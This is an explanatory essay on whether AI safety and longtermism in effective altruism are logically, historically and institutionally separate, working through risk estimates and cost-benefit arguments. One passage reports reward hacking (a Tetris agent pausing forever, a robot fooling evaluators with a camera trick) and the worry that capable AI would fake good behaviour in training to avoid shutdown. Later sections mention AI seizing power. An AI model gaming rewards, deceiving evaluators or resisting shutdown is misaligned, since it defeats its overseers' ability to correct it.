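# Are AI safety and longtermism separate projects? The arguments and the history in effective altruism

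## What the two projects are, and four ways they could be separate

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Both have found supporters and funding in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. People who discuss the movement often treat the two as one thing, while others object that many advocates of AI safety hold no particular view about the far future. The dispute is hard to settle because "separate" can mean several things, as can "AI safety" and "longtermism", to a lesser degree.

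### AI safety and existential risk

Much work in AI safety deals with systems already in use. Testers try to coax a chatbot into giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Interpretability researchers trace a model's internal computations, hoping to predict its behaviour better than they could from its answers alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers topics from verifying that a system works as specified to assessing the risk that people lose control of it. The nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, mandated a series of scientific reports, and the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include every harm from AI, such as bias and loss of privacy, though many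 researchers reserve the name for work on catastrophes from future systems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for the worst of these catastrophes and for others unrelated to AI. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of Bostrom's examples is a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over humans. When its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, which kills everyone. An existential risk in which everyone would die, like this one, is called an extinction risk.

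People can survive an existential catastrophe, however. A world dictatorship that AI police and AI armies kept in power forever would be one, even if many people lived under it. Bostrom does not count a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could eventually recover. Writers use "global catastrophe" for an event that kills a large part of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers, but they set different thresholds for the number of deaths.

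Bostrom's definition thus covers outcomes that different people have different reasons to fear. One category in the 2002 paper is the "whimper", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably drifts away from everything we value. Someone who cares only about people alive now has good reason to worry about the runaway calculating machine, but none to worry about a whimper that takes ten thousand years.

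### Longtermism, weak and strong

Ordinary appeals for long-term thinking, such as those about climate change, look ahead a few decades or perhaps a century. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast this with longtermists' concern for effects thousands or even millions of years away. A longtermist might support better political institutions today because they could still shape people's lives in the distant future.

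Longtermism in its plain form treats the long-run future as one key priority among others, while strong longtermism treats it as the most important consideration in our most important decisions. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose choice of what to study matters most for its effect on the rest of their life and much less for their enjoyment of the next few months. Their thesis about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future means everything after some distant date, say 100 years from the decision. Both claims concern the value a decision-maker can expect given the information available at the time, whatever happens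 later.

Greaves and MacAskill support the thesis by comparing ways to spend money. Their near-future example is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with several attempts to protect the far future. The value of these attempts depends on how many beings one expects to live in that future. Greaves and MacAskill use a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low estimate of 10¹⁸, and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that no digital minds exist.

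| What $100 buys | Lives, if 10²⁴ are to come | Lives, if 10¹⁸ are to come | Lives, if 10¹⁴ are to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

For the AI row, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. The spending therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, that does as much good as saving a billion lives, or 100 lives for every $100. AI work is the only entry that beats bednets in all three columns, but it also has the weakest data behind it. Greaves and MacAskill offer both percentages as cautious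 judgements and say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They also see other uses for longtermist money. A society could pay for research into which interventions work, or put money into a fund for later generations to spend when a better opportunity turns up.

The word "longtermism" is newer than most of these ideas. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the 2021 paper, dates the proposal of the term to October 2017, and he and a colleague, Toby Ord, are usually credited with coining it around that year. Before that, effective altruists had mostly spoken of "people interested in x-risk reduction", where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. MacAskill wanted a different label partly because the old one conflated reducing existential risk with caring about the long run. Someone might think extinction likely enough this century, and preventable enough, to make it a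 priority for the sake of people already alive. Someone else might care a great deal about the distant future but prefer to work on moral values or political institutions.

MacAskill's first definition of longtermism, in 2017, described what philosophers now call strong longtermism. He later used "longtermism" on its own for the weaker claim, and settled on the current wording in 2021. Readers of essays from the term's first years therefore have to check which of the two meanings is intended.

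The absence of the word "longtermism" before 2017 is also poor evidence that nobody held the view. Greaves and MacAskill trace their argument to a 2003 paper by Bostrom and a 2013 dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* goes back further, to Derek Parfit's discussion of extinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and adds that existential risk was a familiar topic among effective altruists before the term was in use.

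### Whose lives count

How bad extinction would be depends on whether anything of value is lost when a couple decides not to have a child who would have enjoyed a good life. Philosophers were already debating this question in the 1960s and 1970s.

The philosopher Jan Narveson thought that utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, should care about making people happy but, as he put it, need not care about making happy people. Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* contrasts an impersonal principle, which might run "We ought to increase happiness", with a person-affecting one, which might run "It is better to do what affects people for the better". A child who is never conceived cannot be affected. On a person-affecting view, we should therefore count what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway, and see no loss when other possible people never exist. On an impersonal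 view, we should also count lives that may or may not begin. The essay *Population Ethics* describes the best-known version, the total view, on which having a happy child is good in itself, apart from what the child does for anyone else.

The two views give very different totals for the loss from extinction. Both count the roughly eight billion deaths, but the impersonal view adds all the good lives that would have followed, at least 10¹⁴ on Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues against every version of the person-affecting view and draws the practical conclusion that governments and individuals should do more to prevent human extinction this century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies the same distinction to AI, observing that each person's own risk of dying stands out from a person-affecting perspective,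 while existential risk becomes a central concern from an impersonal one.

The impersonal view differs from longtermism. Someone can believe that future lives have great value but doubt that anything we do now has a predictable effect on them. People who hold the impersonal view also care about people alive now, so they can accept an argument for reducing AI risk that rests only on the interests of those people, which we can call the present-generation case.

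### Effective altruism and its organisations

*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) describes effective altruism as two linked projects. The intellectual project is to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and the practical project is to act on the results. The paper's list of the movement's achievements for 2016 includes bednets for 6.5 million children, cage-free conditions for 360 million hens, and support for technical AI safety as a part of mainstream machine learning. Effective altruists use the term "cause areas" for fields such as global health, animal welfare, and AI safety.

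The definition of effective altruism does not specify a cause area. It includes the working assumption that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, but MacAskill spells out this equality only for comparisons between worlds that contain exactly the same people, and he leaves open whether it is good to add people. A person can therefore be an effective altruist without being a longtermist or taking any interest in AI.

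The organisations started with different aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Since 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its main subject has been how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study existential risks, according to Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. GiveWell researches charities in depth to find the most effective ones. Giving What We Can, which Ord started at Oxford, asks its members to pledge at least 10% of their income for the rest of their lives. MacAskill and Ben Todd launched 80,000 Hours in 2011 to advise people on careers that do a lot of good.

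The Centre for Effective Altruism began mainly as a single charity through which Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours could hire staff. Seventeen people voted on its name in December 2011. (MacAskill's chapter gives the date as 3 December, and *Timeline of effective altruism* gives it as 5 December.) The founders did not expect the public to hear much of the centre, but the effective altruism movement took its name from it.

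Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces it to 2011, when Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were starting a foundation called Good Ventures and asked GiveWell for guidance. The partnership became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It announced its present name in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

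### Four questions in one phrase

People who ask whether AI safety and longtermism are separate projects may be asking whether they are logically separate, meaning that the argument for one doesn't need the premises of the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 5% chance that it kills everyone if it comes. Together these give every living person a 2.5% chance of being killed by it, and that figure doesn't depend on any belief about the far future. Whether longtermism depends on AI safety is a separate question, and the answer could be different. A longtermist who thinks AI is harmless can still work on asteroids and pandemics.

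A second question is whether the same people hold both sets of beliefs, and which set moves them to act. We cannot answer this by logic, because people often have more reasons than they need. A researcher may fear for both her children and the next million years, and either fear might have been enough to motivate her work. Published arguments are an uncertain guide to motives too. Bostrom made the lasting loss of human potential a subject of study in his 2002 paper, but he wrote his 2026 paper on superintelligence entirely from the person-affecting perspective and left the impersonal one for later work.

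The two projects could also be separate in their history, but their origins would not show whether they are separate today. AI safety could have developed alongside longtermism and no longer depend on it, just as chemistry no longer depends on alchemy. Projects that began separately may also have become connected since.

Finally, the projects may share money, staff and labels. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, Open Philanthropy once had two chief executives. Holden Karnofsky oversaw grants in biosecurity, AI safety and longtermism, and Alexander Berger oversaw global health. An arrangement like this may follow from a shared philosophy, or only from the need to divide the work between two people.

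For MIRI, the answers differ widely. It now argues that AI companies are on course to build smarter-than-human systems before anyone knows how to make them safe, that "the default outcome is human extinction", and that development should stop until someone solves the problem. If that is right, everyone alive has a reason to agree, so the argument does not logically depend on longtermism. MIRI's history separates the two projects less clearly. MIRI dates its founding to 2000, eleven years before effective altruism had a name, and says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky came to see the danger within the next three years, in the same period in which Bostrom was writing about existential risk. MIRI's funding has tied it closely to effective altruism and its longtermist wing. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*,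 it had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy and over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by July 2022. None of these facts establishes what MIRI's staff and donors care about, and one would have to ask them to find out. Some may have wanted to protect their own families, and others the 10²⁴ people who might come later.

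## Which premises each project needs

### The case for AI safety in four premises

A researcher can try to stop today's chatbots from misleading their users without any theory about the future, but the case for working to prevent AI catastrophes needs one. That case has four premises. Three are empirical: AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe is coming, it may well cause one, and work done now can make that less likely. The fourth is a value judgment that the catastrophe would be bad enough to justify the work.

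Published estimates of AI risk usually combine the chance that powerful AI arrives with the chance that it then goes badly. In 2020 Ord gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century and a 20% chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe, or 10% overall. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley wrote for *Essays on Longtermism*, lists this alongside other estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the subject in 2021, thought it 65% likely that by 2070 people would be able to build AI that plans and outperforms humans in important domains, and put the existential risk from such systems by that date at more than 10%. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment.

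Shulman and Thornley begin their explanation of the danger with how developers train AI. Developers write a reward function, which scores a system's outputs, and the training process adjusts the system until it scores well. Systems often score well in ways that nobody intended. One paused Tetris forever so that it never lost. Another used a camera trick to convince human evaluators that a robot hand had completed its task. A third, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game, kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. Developers could switch these systems off or change the reward. But Shulman and Thornley worry that a much more capable system would recognise that being switched off would keep it from its goal, and would behave well in training until nobody could stop it.

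This argument does not depend on longtermism. The premise about value matters only in deciding whether the danger justifies the expense. Suppose there is a 50% chance of dangerous AI, a 20% chance that it then kills everyone, and a research programme that would prevent one such catastrophe in a thousand. The programme lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That is worth 800,000 lives to someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today, and ten billion to someone who also counts 10¹⁴ future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate. The programme could be about 12,500 times less likely to prevent extinction and still have as much expected value for the second person as it now has for the first. But if AI poses no danger, or if the research achieves nothing, the programme is useless to both.

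Whether AI safety needs longtermism therefore depends on the odds. If they are poor enough, only an enormous future could justify the work.

### What governments would pay to protect people alive now

Shulman and Thornley apply the method that US government agencies use to assess rules on road safety and pollution. The agencies estimate how much people will pay for a slightly smaller risk of death, by asking them or by looking at the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of that range.

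Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) to get a risk of at least 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Five billion people will make up at least five-ninths of the world's population over the next decade, so on these estimates an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

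The programme they propose would cost $319.6 billion over the decade, which they describe as "less than $400 billion". Nearly $300 billion would pay for pandemic defences, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines, and a network to detect new pathogens in rivers and wastewater. Up to $10 billion would go to measures against nuclear war, and up to another $10 billion to AI safety research and policy work.

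Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole programme would lower the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation, which at $7 million each would be worth $1.27 trillion if the benefit came at once. But they assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the higher of the two rates that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use, the benefit is worth $646 billion. The programme therefore passes the test even when benefits to people outside the United States are excluded.

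It also passes if the government ignores everyone not yet born. About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people who were already alive in 2025. Those life-years are worth about $517 billion, still more than the cost. The rest would belong to children born between 2025 and 2035, so the full $646 billion includes nothing for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, which they think goes too far as a guide for governments because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

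### How far the estimates could be wrong

The weakest number in this calculation is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it with a thought experiment about a huge collection of worlds that match everything we know about ours and differ in everything we are unsure of. They claim that their programme would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but they offer no study of what any part of the programme would achieve. On their figures for the total risk, a 0.1-point reduction means preventing about one catastrophe in eighteen.

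A break-even calculation can test such an assumption by finding the smallest reduction in risk at which the programme still pays for itself. If each 0.1-point reduction is worth $646 billion, a programme costing $400 billion breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the assumed effect could shrink by a little over a third. Shulman and Thornley do not work out a separate figure for AI, but dividing the $10 billion for AI by the same $646 billion gives a break-even reduction of about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000 of preventing a global catastrophe during the decade.

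That is an undemanding standard. Ord's 10% for AI, spread evenly over the century, comes to about 1% per decade, and the AI work would have to remove only about one part in 700 of that risk. If Ord's estimate were a hundred times too high, the work would have to remove about a seventh of the risk, which is a lot to expect of $10 billion. If the estimate were a thousand times too high, even removing all of the risk would not justify the cost. The present-generation case for this level of spending therefore works even if the risk is much lower than Ord thinks, as long as it is well above the one-in-a-million level at which people ignore most dangers.

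Several things should lower our confidence that the risk is that high. Shulman and Thornley themselves call the AI estimates "the most speculative", because nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already existed when they wrote and human-level AI did not. They also note that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. The estimates of Ord, Carlsmith and the survey respondents agree to within a factor of about two, but they are all judgements about an unprecedented event, so nobody can check them against past cases.

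Shulman and Thornley also treat all of Ord's 10% as a risk of at least five billion deaths, but his estimate is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes where people survive under permanent AI control. If half of the AI catastrophes left people alive, the number of lives at stake would halve and the break-even reduction would double to 0.003 points, which is still small.

Shulman and Thornley have an argument for pandemic spending that doesn't rely on such forecasts. Economists put the total American cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size seem to come about once a century. If the government could lower the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8%, that alone would justify spending $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. There is no comparable argument for AI safety. The AI part of the programme passes a cost-benefit test because it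 is cheap and because so many people would die if the worst estimates were right.

### A young person's chance of dying from AI

A pseudonymous writer made a more personal version of the argument in 2022, irritated that people kept describing AI safety as a longtermist cause. The writer, a 23-year-old man in the United Kingdom, calculated his own chance of dying from AI within 30 years. He took the probability of human-level AI arriving in each year from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He took the chance of existential catastrophe if such AI arrived, 7.9%, from Carlsmith's report, and his chance of dying from anything else from British actuarial tables. By his estimate, he had a 3.7% chance of dying from AI by 2052 and a 5.3% chance of dying from natural causes. If he died in that period, the probability that AI would be the cause was therefore 3.7 out of 9,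 or 41%.

A reader noticed that the writer had counted some deaths from AI in years when he would already have died of something else. Correcting this changed the result only slightly. The same reader objected, more seriously, that the 41% should not motivate anyone. Few people die young, and those who do die from the things that kill young people, so a bus looks like a far greater threat than Alzheimer's disease if we count only deaths before age 53. The comparison would be a sensible guide to action for someone who placed no value on his life after 2052.

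The writer accepted most of this, but replied that a death at 30 takes away many more years of life than a death from Alzheimer's. This is a good reason to drop the 41% and keep the 3.7%. If he would lose 40 years on average by dying from AI, a 3.7% chance of it shortens his life expectancy by about a year and a half. This measure doesn't depend on an arbitrary cut-off at 30 years, and by it AI would still be a serious danger to him if Cotra's and Carlsmith's figures were right. He conceded that they might well be too high, since almost everyone who had analysed the question closely had already been worried about AI.

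### How shorter forecasts change the calculation

Cotra's forecast is now the most out-of-date input. The 3.7% and the 7.9% together imply that the writer put the chance of human-level AI by 2052 at about 47%. Forecasters in late 2026 expect it much sooner, though they define the milestone differently. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published that month, Ege Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

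If we assume such AI will certainly arrive before 2052 and change nothing else, the writer's chance of dying from AI rises to 7.9%, and the 41% becomes 60%. The chance of dying from AI cannot rise further unless Carlsmith's estimate of the danger once AI exists changes. The writer did expect the danger to be greater if AI came early, since researchers would have less time to make it safe, but that judgement is separate from the forecast of when AI will arrive.

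Shulman and Thornley spread Ord's risk evenly over a century, though they admitted that the years of greatest danger might be more than a decade away. Forecasts that AI will arrive sooner change their calculation in three ways. If human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving within this decade, and the risk if it does is Ord's 20%, then the risk from AI over the decade is 10%, about ten times what the even spread implies. Discounting at 7% a year also matters less, because a benefit that comes in two years loses only about 13% of its value, while one that comes in ten years loses half. And the share of the benefit that goes to people already alive rises above 80%, because fewer children will be born before the danger arrives.

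Short timelines may also weaken the premise that work can help, because a research programme that needs fifteen years cannot prevent a catastrophe in three. They therefore make the present-generation case more urgent without settling how much good an extra dollar would do. Even if timelines are short, longtermists and people concerned only with the present generation can still disagree, as Bostrom's papers on delaying AI show.

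### Whether someone focused on the present should choose AI

A risk can be large and worth reducing while some other problem remains a better use of a donor's money. A government that will pay $7 million to save a life is using a much lower standard than a donor who can save one for $4,000 with bednets. To match the bednets, the $10 billion for AI safety would have to save 2.5 million lives in expectation, which means lowering the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.05 percentage points. That is about 32 times the government's break-even figure. It is around one-twentieth of the 1% risk that Ord's estimate implies for a decade, or one two-hundredth of the higher risk if AI has an even chance of arriving this decade. Shulman and Thornley's whole programme would cost up to $80,000 for each life saved worldwide on their cautious assumption, or up to twenty times as much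 as bednets.

Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI lead to a similar result if we count only people alive today. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, as they assumed, and the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the money saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the lower end of the expert judgements they cite, instead of the 0.1% they assumed, the cost falls to $1,250 and AI safety does better than bednets. Nobody knows the chance to within a factor of ten. This uncertainty can change the choice for someone who values only the present generation, but it matters far less to a longtermist.

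Other options could do better than either. Greaves and MacAskill note that work to spare animals on factory farms may be more cost-effective than bednets, and set it aside only because comparing different species is hard. An effective altruist with the skills for technical AI safety work put the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at between 1% and 5%, but explained in an online discussion why they had chosen something else. Lowering the risk by one in a million would be worth as much as averting 8,000 deaths, but they expected to do more good than that by other means over a career, and feared that technical safety work makes AI more useful and so brings the danger closer. If that fear is justified, the premise that the work helps is false, whatever theory of value one accepts.

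The 41% estimate did not come with a claim that AI was obviously the most important cause on a person-affecting view either. Its author thought the cost-effectiveness had to be worked out first. But he expected AI to rank first for anyone who valued the long-run future at, say, two to ten times the present, and thought a factor of 10³⁰ unnecessary. Many people care somewhat about their descendants in this way without thinking that distant generations outweigh everything else.

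Self-interest gives still less reason to work on the problem. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people would benefit from a safer world, but working for one is in very few people's interest, because anyone who does so bears a large part of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. The writer who used the 41% figure made the same point about his own career. The present-generation case therefore still requires people to care about strangers, even though it doesn't require them to care about future generations.

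### Longtermism without a premise about AI

The case for longtermism instead has to explain how we can help people thousands of years from now, given that most effects of our actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill call this problem the washing-out hypothesis, and their answer to it is abstract enough that it doesn't depend on any assumption about AI.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" defines a persistent state as a condition of the world that, once reached, we can expect to last for an extremely long time. Suppose the world is not yet in either of two such states, but might settle into one of them in the foreseeable future. If one is much better than the other, and we can do something now to make it more likely, the effect of our action will last as long as the state does. Human extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, because a species like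 ours is very unlikely to evolve again. Humanity's continued existence can be another, if we expect it to last.

Asteroids fit this description and don't involve AI. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across will hit Earth in the next century at 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that with advance warning we could remove 5% of that danger by deflecting the asteroid or storing food. Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion and reduce extinction risk by about three in a trillion. That would still do more good than spending the same money on bednets if at least 10¹⁸ people will live in the future.

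The argument needs other premises. Future lives must count for as much as present ones, however distant they are. Greaves and MacAskill call this near-essential, since even a modest yearly discount would shrink a benefit thousands of years away to almost nothing. We must also be willing to act on very small probabilities of very large gains. And where the aim is to prevent extinction, it must be a great loss if future people never exist, which people who hold a person-affecting view deny.

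Greaves and MacAskill use AI as an example, and it makes their case much harder to reject, because it is the only example that beats bednets on their most restricted estimate of the future population. Less favourable numbers would reverse even that result. If the chance of AI catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed 0.001% of that risk, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives, compared with 0.025 if spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill think such scepticism is unreasonable, but acknowledge that others disagree.

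AI also gives Greaves and MacAskill an answer to people who hold person-affecting views. A superintelligence that seized power might settle other planets and create an enormous population of conscious digital beings. A dictator might hand power to an AI programmed with his own goals, and might also want many human followers. In either case, vast numbers of beings will exist whatever we do, and work on AI could affect how well they live. Greaves and MacAskill argue that many person-affecting views can recognise a benefit in making those lives better, although the narrowest cannot, because the better future would contain different individuals from the worse one. A premise about AI therefore lets them do without a controversial premise about population.

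Other longtermist projects, such as a fund for later generations to spend, don't need such a premise. Greaves and MacAskill observe that risky investments earned about 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. Even if there were a 90% chance that someone would misuse the money at some point in the coming century, the risk would be only about 2% a year, so the fund's growth rate could exceed its annual risk of loss. They mention Benjamin Franklin's gift of £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, which was to pay out partly after 100 years and partly after 200. By 1990, Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million.

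Refuges are another project of this kind. Shulman and Thornley describe well-equipped shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, so a cost-benefit analysis would justify little spending on them. But even a small group of survivors could keep a catastrophe from ending human history. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the $1.65 billion would be enough to build extensive refuges. A longtermist might also try to prevent a totalitarian world government, or to improve the values that societies will hold in the distant future.

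It is less clear how much a longtermist should spend on such things. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal form of longtermism, which the standard arguments establish, from a more expansive one, and don't decide which is more plausible. If the far future gave us strong reasons to act in only a few areas, and AI were the main one, longtermism could still be true without AI, but it would then recommend very little.

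### How high risk reduces the value of preventing extinction

Many longtermists believe that existential risk is high today and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that these two beliefs are in tension. He accepts expected value and the impersonal view for the sake of argument, so his opponents cannot reply by defending their ethics.

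Thorstad starts with a simple model adapted from Ord. Let v be the value of one century of human life, and r the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as a single century, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand times as much.

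Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave the later risks as they are. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If we survive, we get this century's value v and can expect a further v(1 − r)/r from later centuries, which together make v/r. The value of our action is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

fr × v/r = fv.

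The answer does not depend on the risk r. Halving a 20% risk does as much good as halving a 2% risk, because the larger reduction now is offset by the larger risk that remains in later centuries. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would gain only the value of one century. An action that removes a trillionth of the risk gains a trillionth of a century's value, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

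Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate assumes ten billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries. At a constant risk, humanity could expect to last that long only if the risk were about 1 in 10,000 per century. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six. If it stayed there, the expected number of future lives would be about 50 billion, 2,000 times fewer than in the restricted estimate.

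Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the astronomical figure. Preventing extinction is worth more if each century is more valuable than the last, because more people live in it or they live better. Suppose value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred of ours. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth nearly 50,000 centuries if the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 centuries if it is 20%. Assuming that we can reduce the risk in all future centuries at once doesn't help much either. If every century has the same value and the risk is 20%, a permanent 10% reduction is worth five-ninths of a century.

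Extinction still matters in Thorstad's simple model. At ten billion lives per century, cutting this century's risk by 1% is worth 100 million lives. He allows that some efforts to reduce the risk may be so cost-effective that their benefits to people alive today would justify them. But the model removes most of the extra reason longtermists have to reduce the risk, compared with people who care only about the present generation. High near-term risk strengthens the case for reducing it for the sake of people alive now, but if that risk never falls, it also leaves less of a long-run future to protect.

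### Why some longtermists need AI to make the world safe

The reply that Thorstad takes most seriously is the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will become very low if we survive the next few centuries. If this is true, the value of acting now depends mainly on our chance of reaching the safe period and how long we could expect to survive in it. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% if the risk were 20% per century until the perils ended. In the table, v again stands for the value of one century.

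| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will pass after the weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the remaining time. The astronomical case therefore needs the perils to end soon and the later risk to be tiny.

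Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting this unconvincing. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how greater wisdom would cut the risk a thousandfold. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but the technologies that produce the risk may improve too. Colonies on other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but most longtermists think engineered diseases and AI are much greater threats, and a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that could take over Earth. Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself will end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions to settle in the same paper.

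Several longtermists rely on that argument. Shulman gave a version of it in September 2022, in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought it quite likely that the risk would approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived. He expected AI that shares human goals to block threats from AI that does not, and AI police to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He also cited other technologies, such as cheap ways to detect and sterilise pathogens.

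One reader objected that a well-behaved AI would have to defeat its rivals almost every time. If rogue systems kept appearing, the risk from them alone might be 1% to 5% per century, enough to make a very long future unlikely. The reply was that a rogue AI is most dangerous now, while there are still unused resources it could use to multiply, and that it would be hopelessly outnumbered in a world that already had trillions of trustworthy AI systems for every human. The essay itself also argues that an AI that shares our goals at first may later stop sharing them or fall into the wrong hands, so the danger never fully goes away.

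The disagreement greatly changes the estimated value of reducing present risk. In the same discussion, someone defended a risk in later centuries of about one in a million per century. If AI brought the risk down to that level by the end of this century, a 10% cut in a present risk of 20% would be worth about 20,000 centuries in Thorstad's model, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never fell. With an even chance that the risk falls to one in a million and an even chance that it stays at 20%, the cut is still worth about 10,000 centuries. Shulman argues that people who project today's risk into the distant future can avoid such astronomical values only if they are almost certain that humanity will never become safe. A critic can reply that a small chance of an immense future shouldn't decide what we do now, but that objection concerns the ethics of acting on long odds, a question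 Thorstad had hoped to avoid.

Thorstad's model covers only extinction, but an AI might seize power and keep humans alive. Greaves and MacAskill stress that AI could lock in a bad but populous civilisation. This would matter for millions of years only if the AI's rule lasted that long, so the argument still requires AI to bring a stability that humanity has never had.

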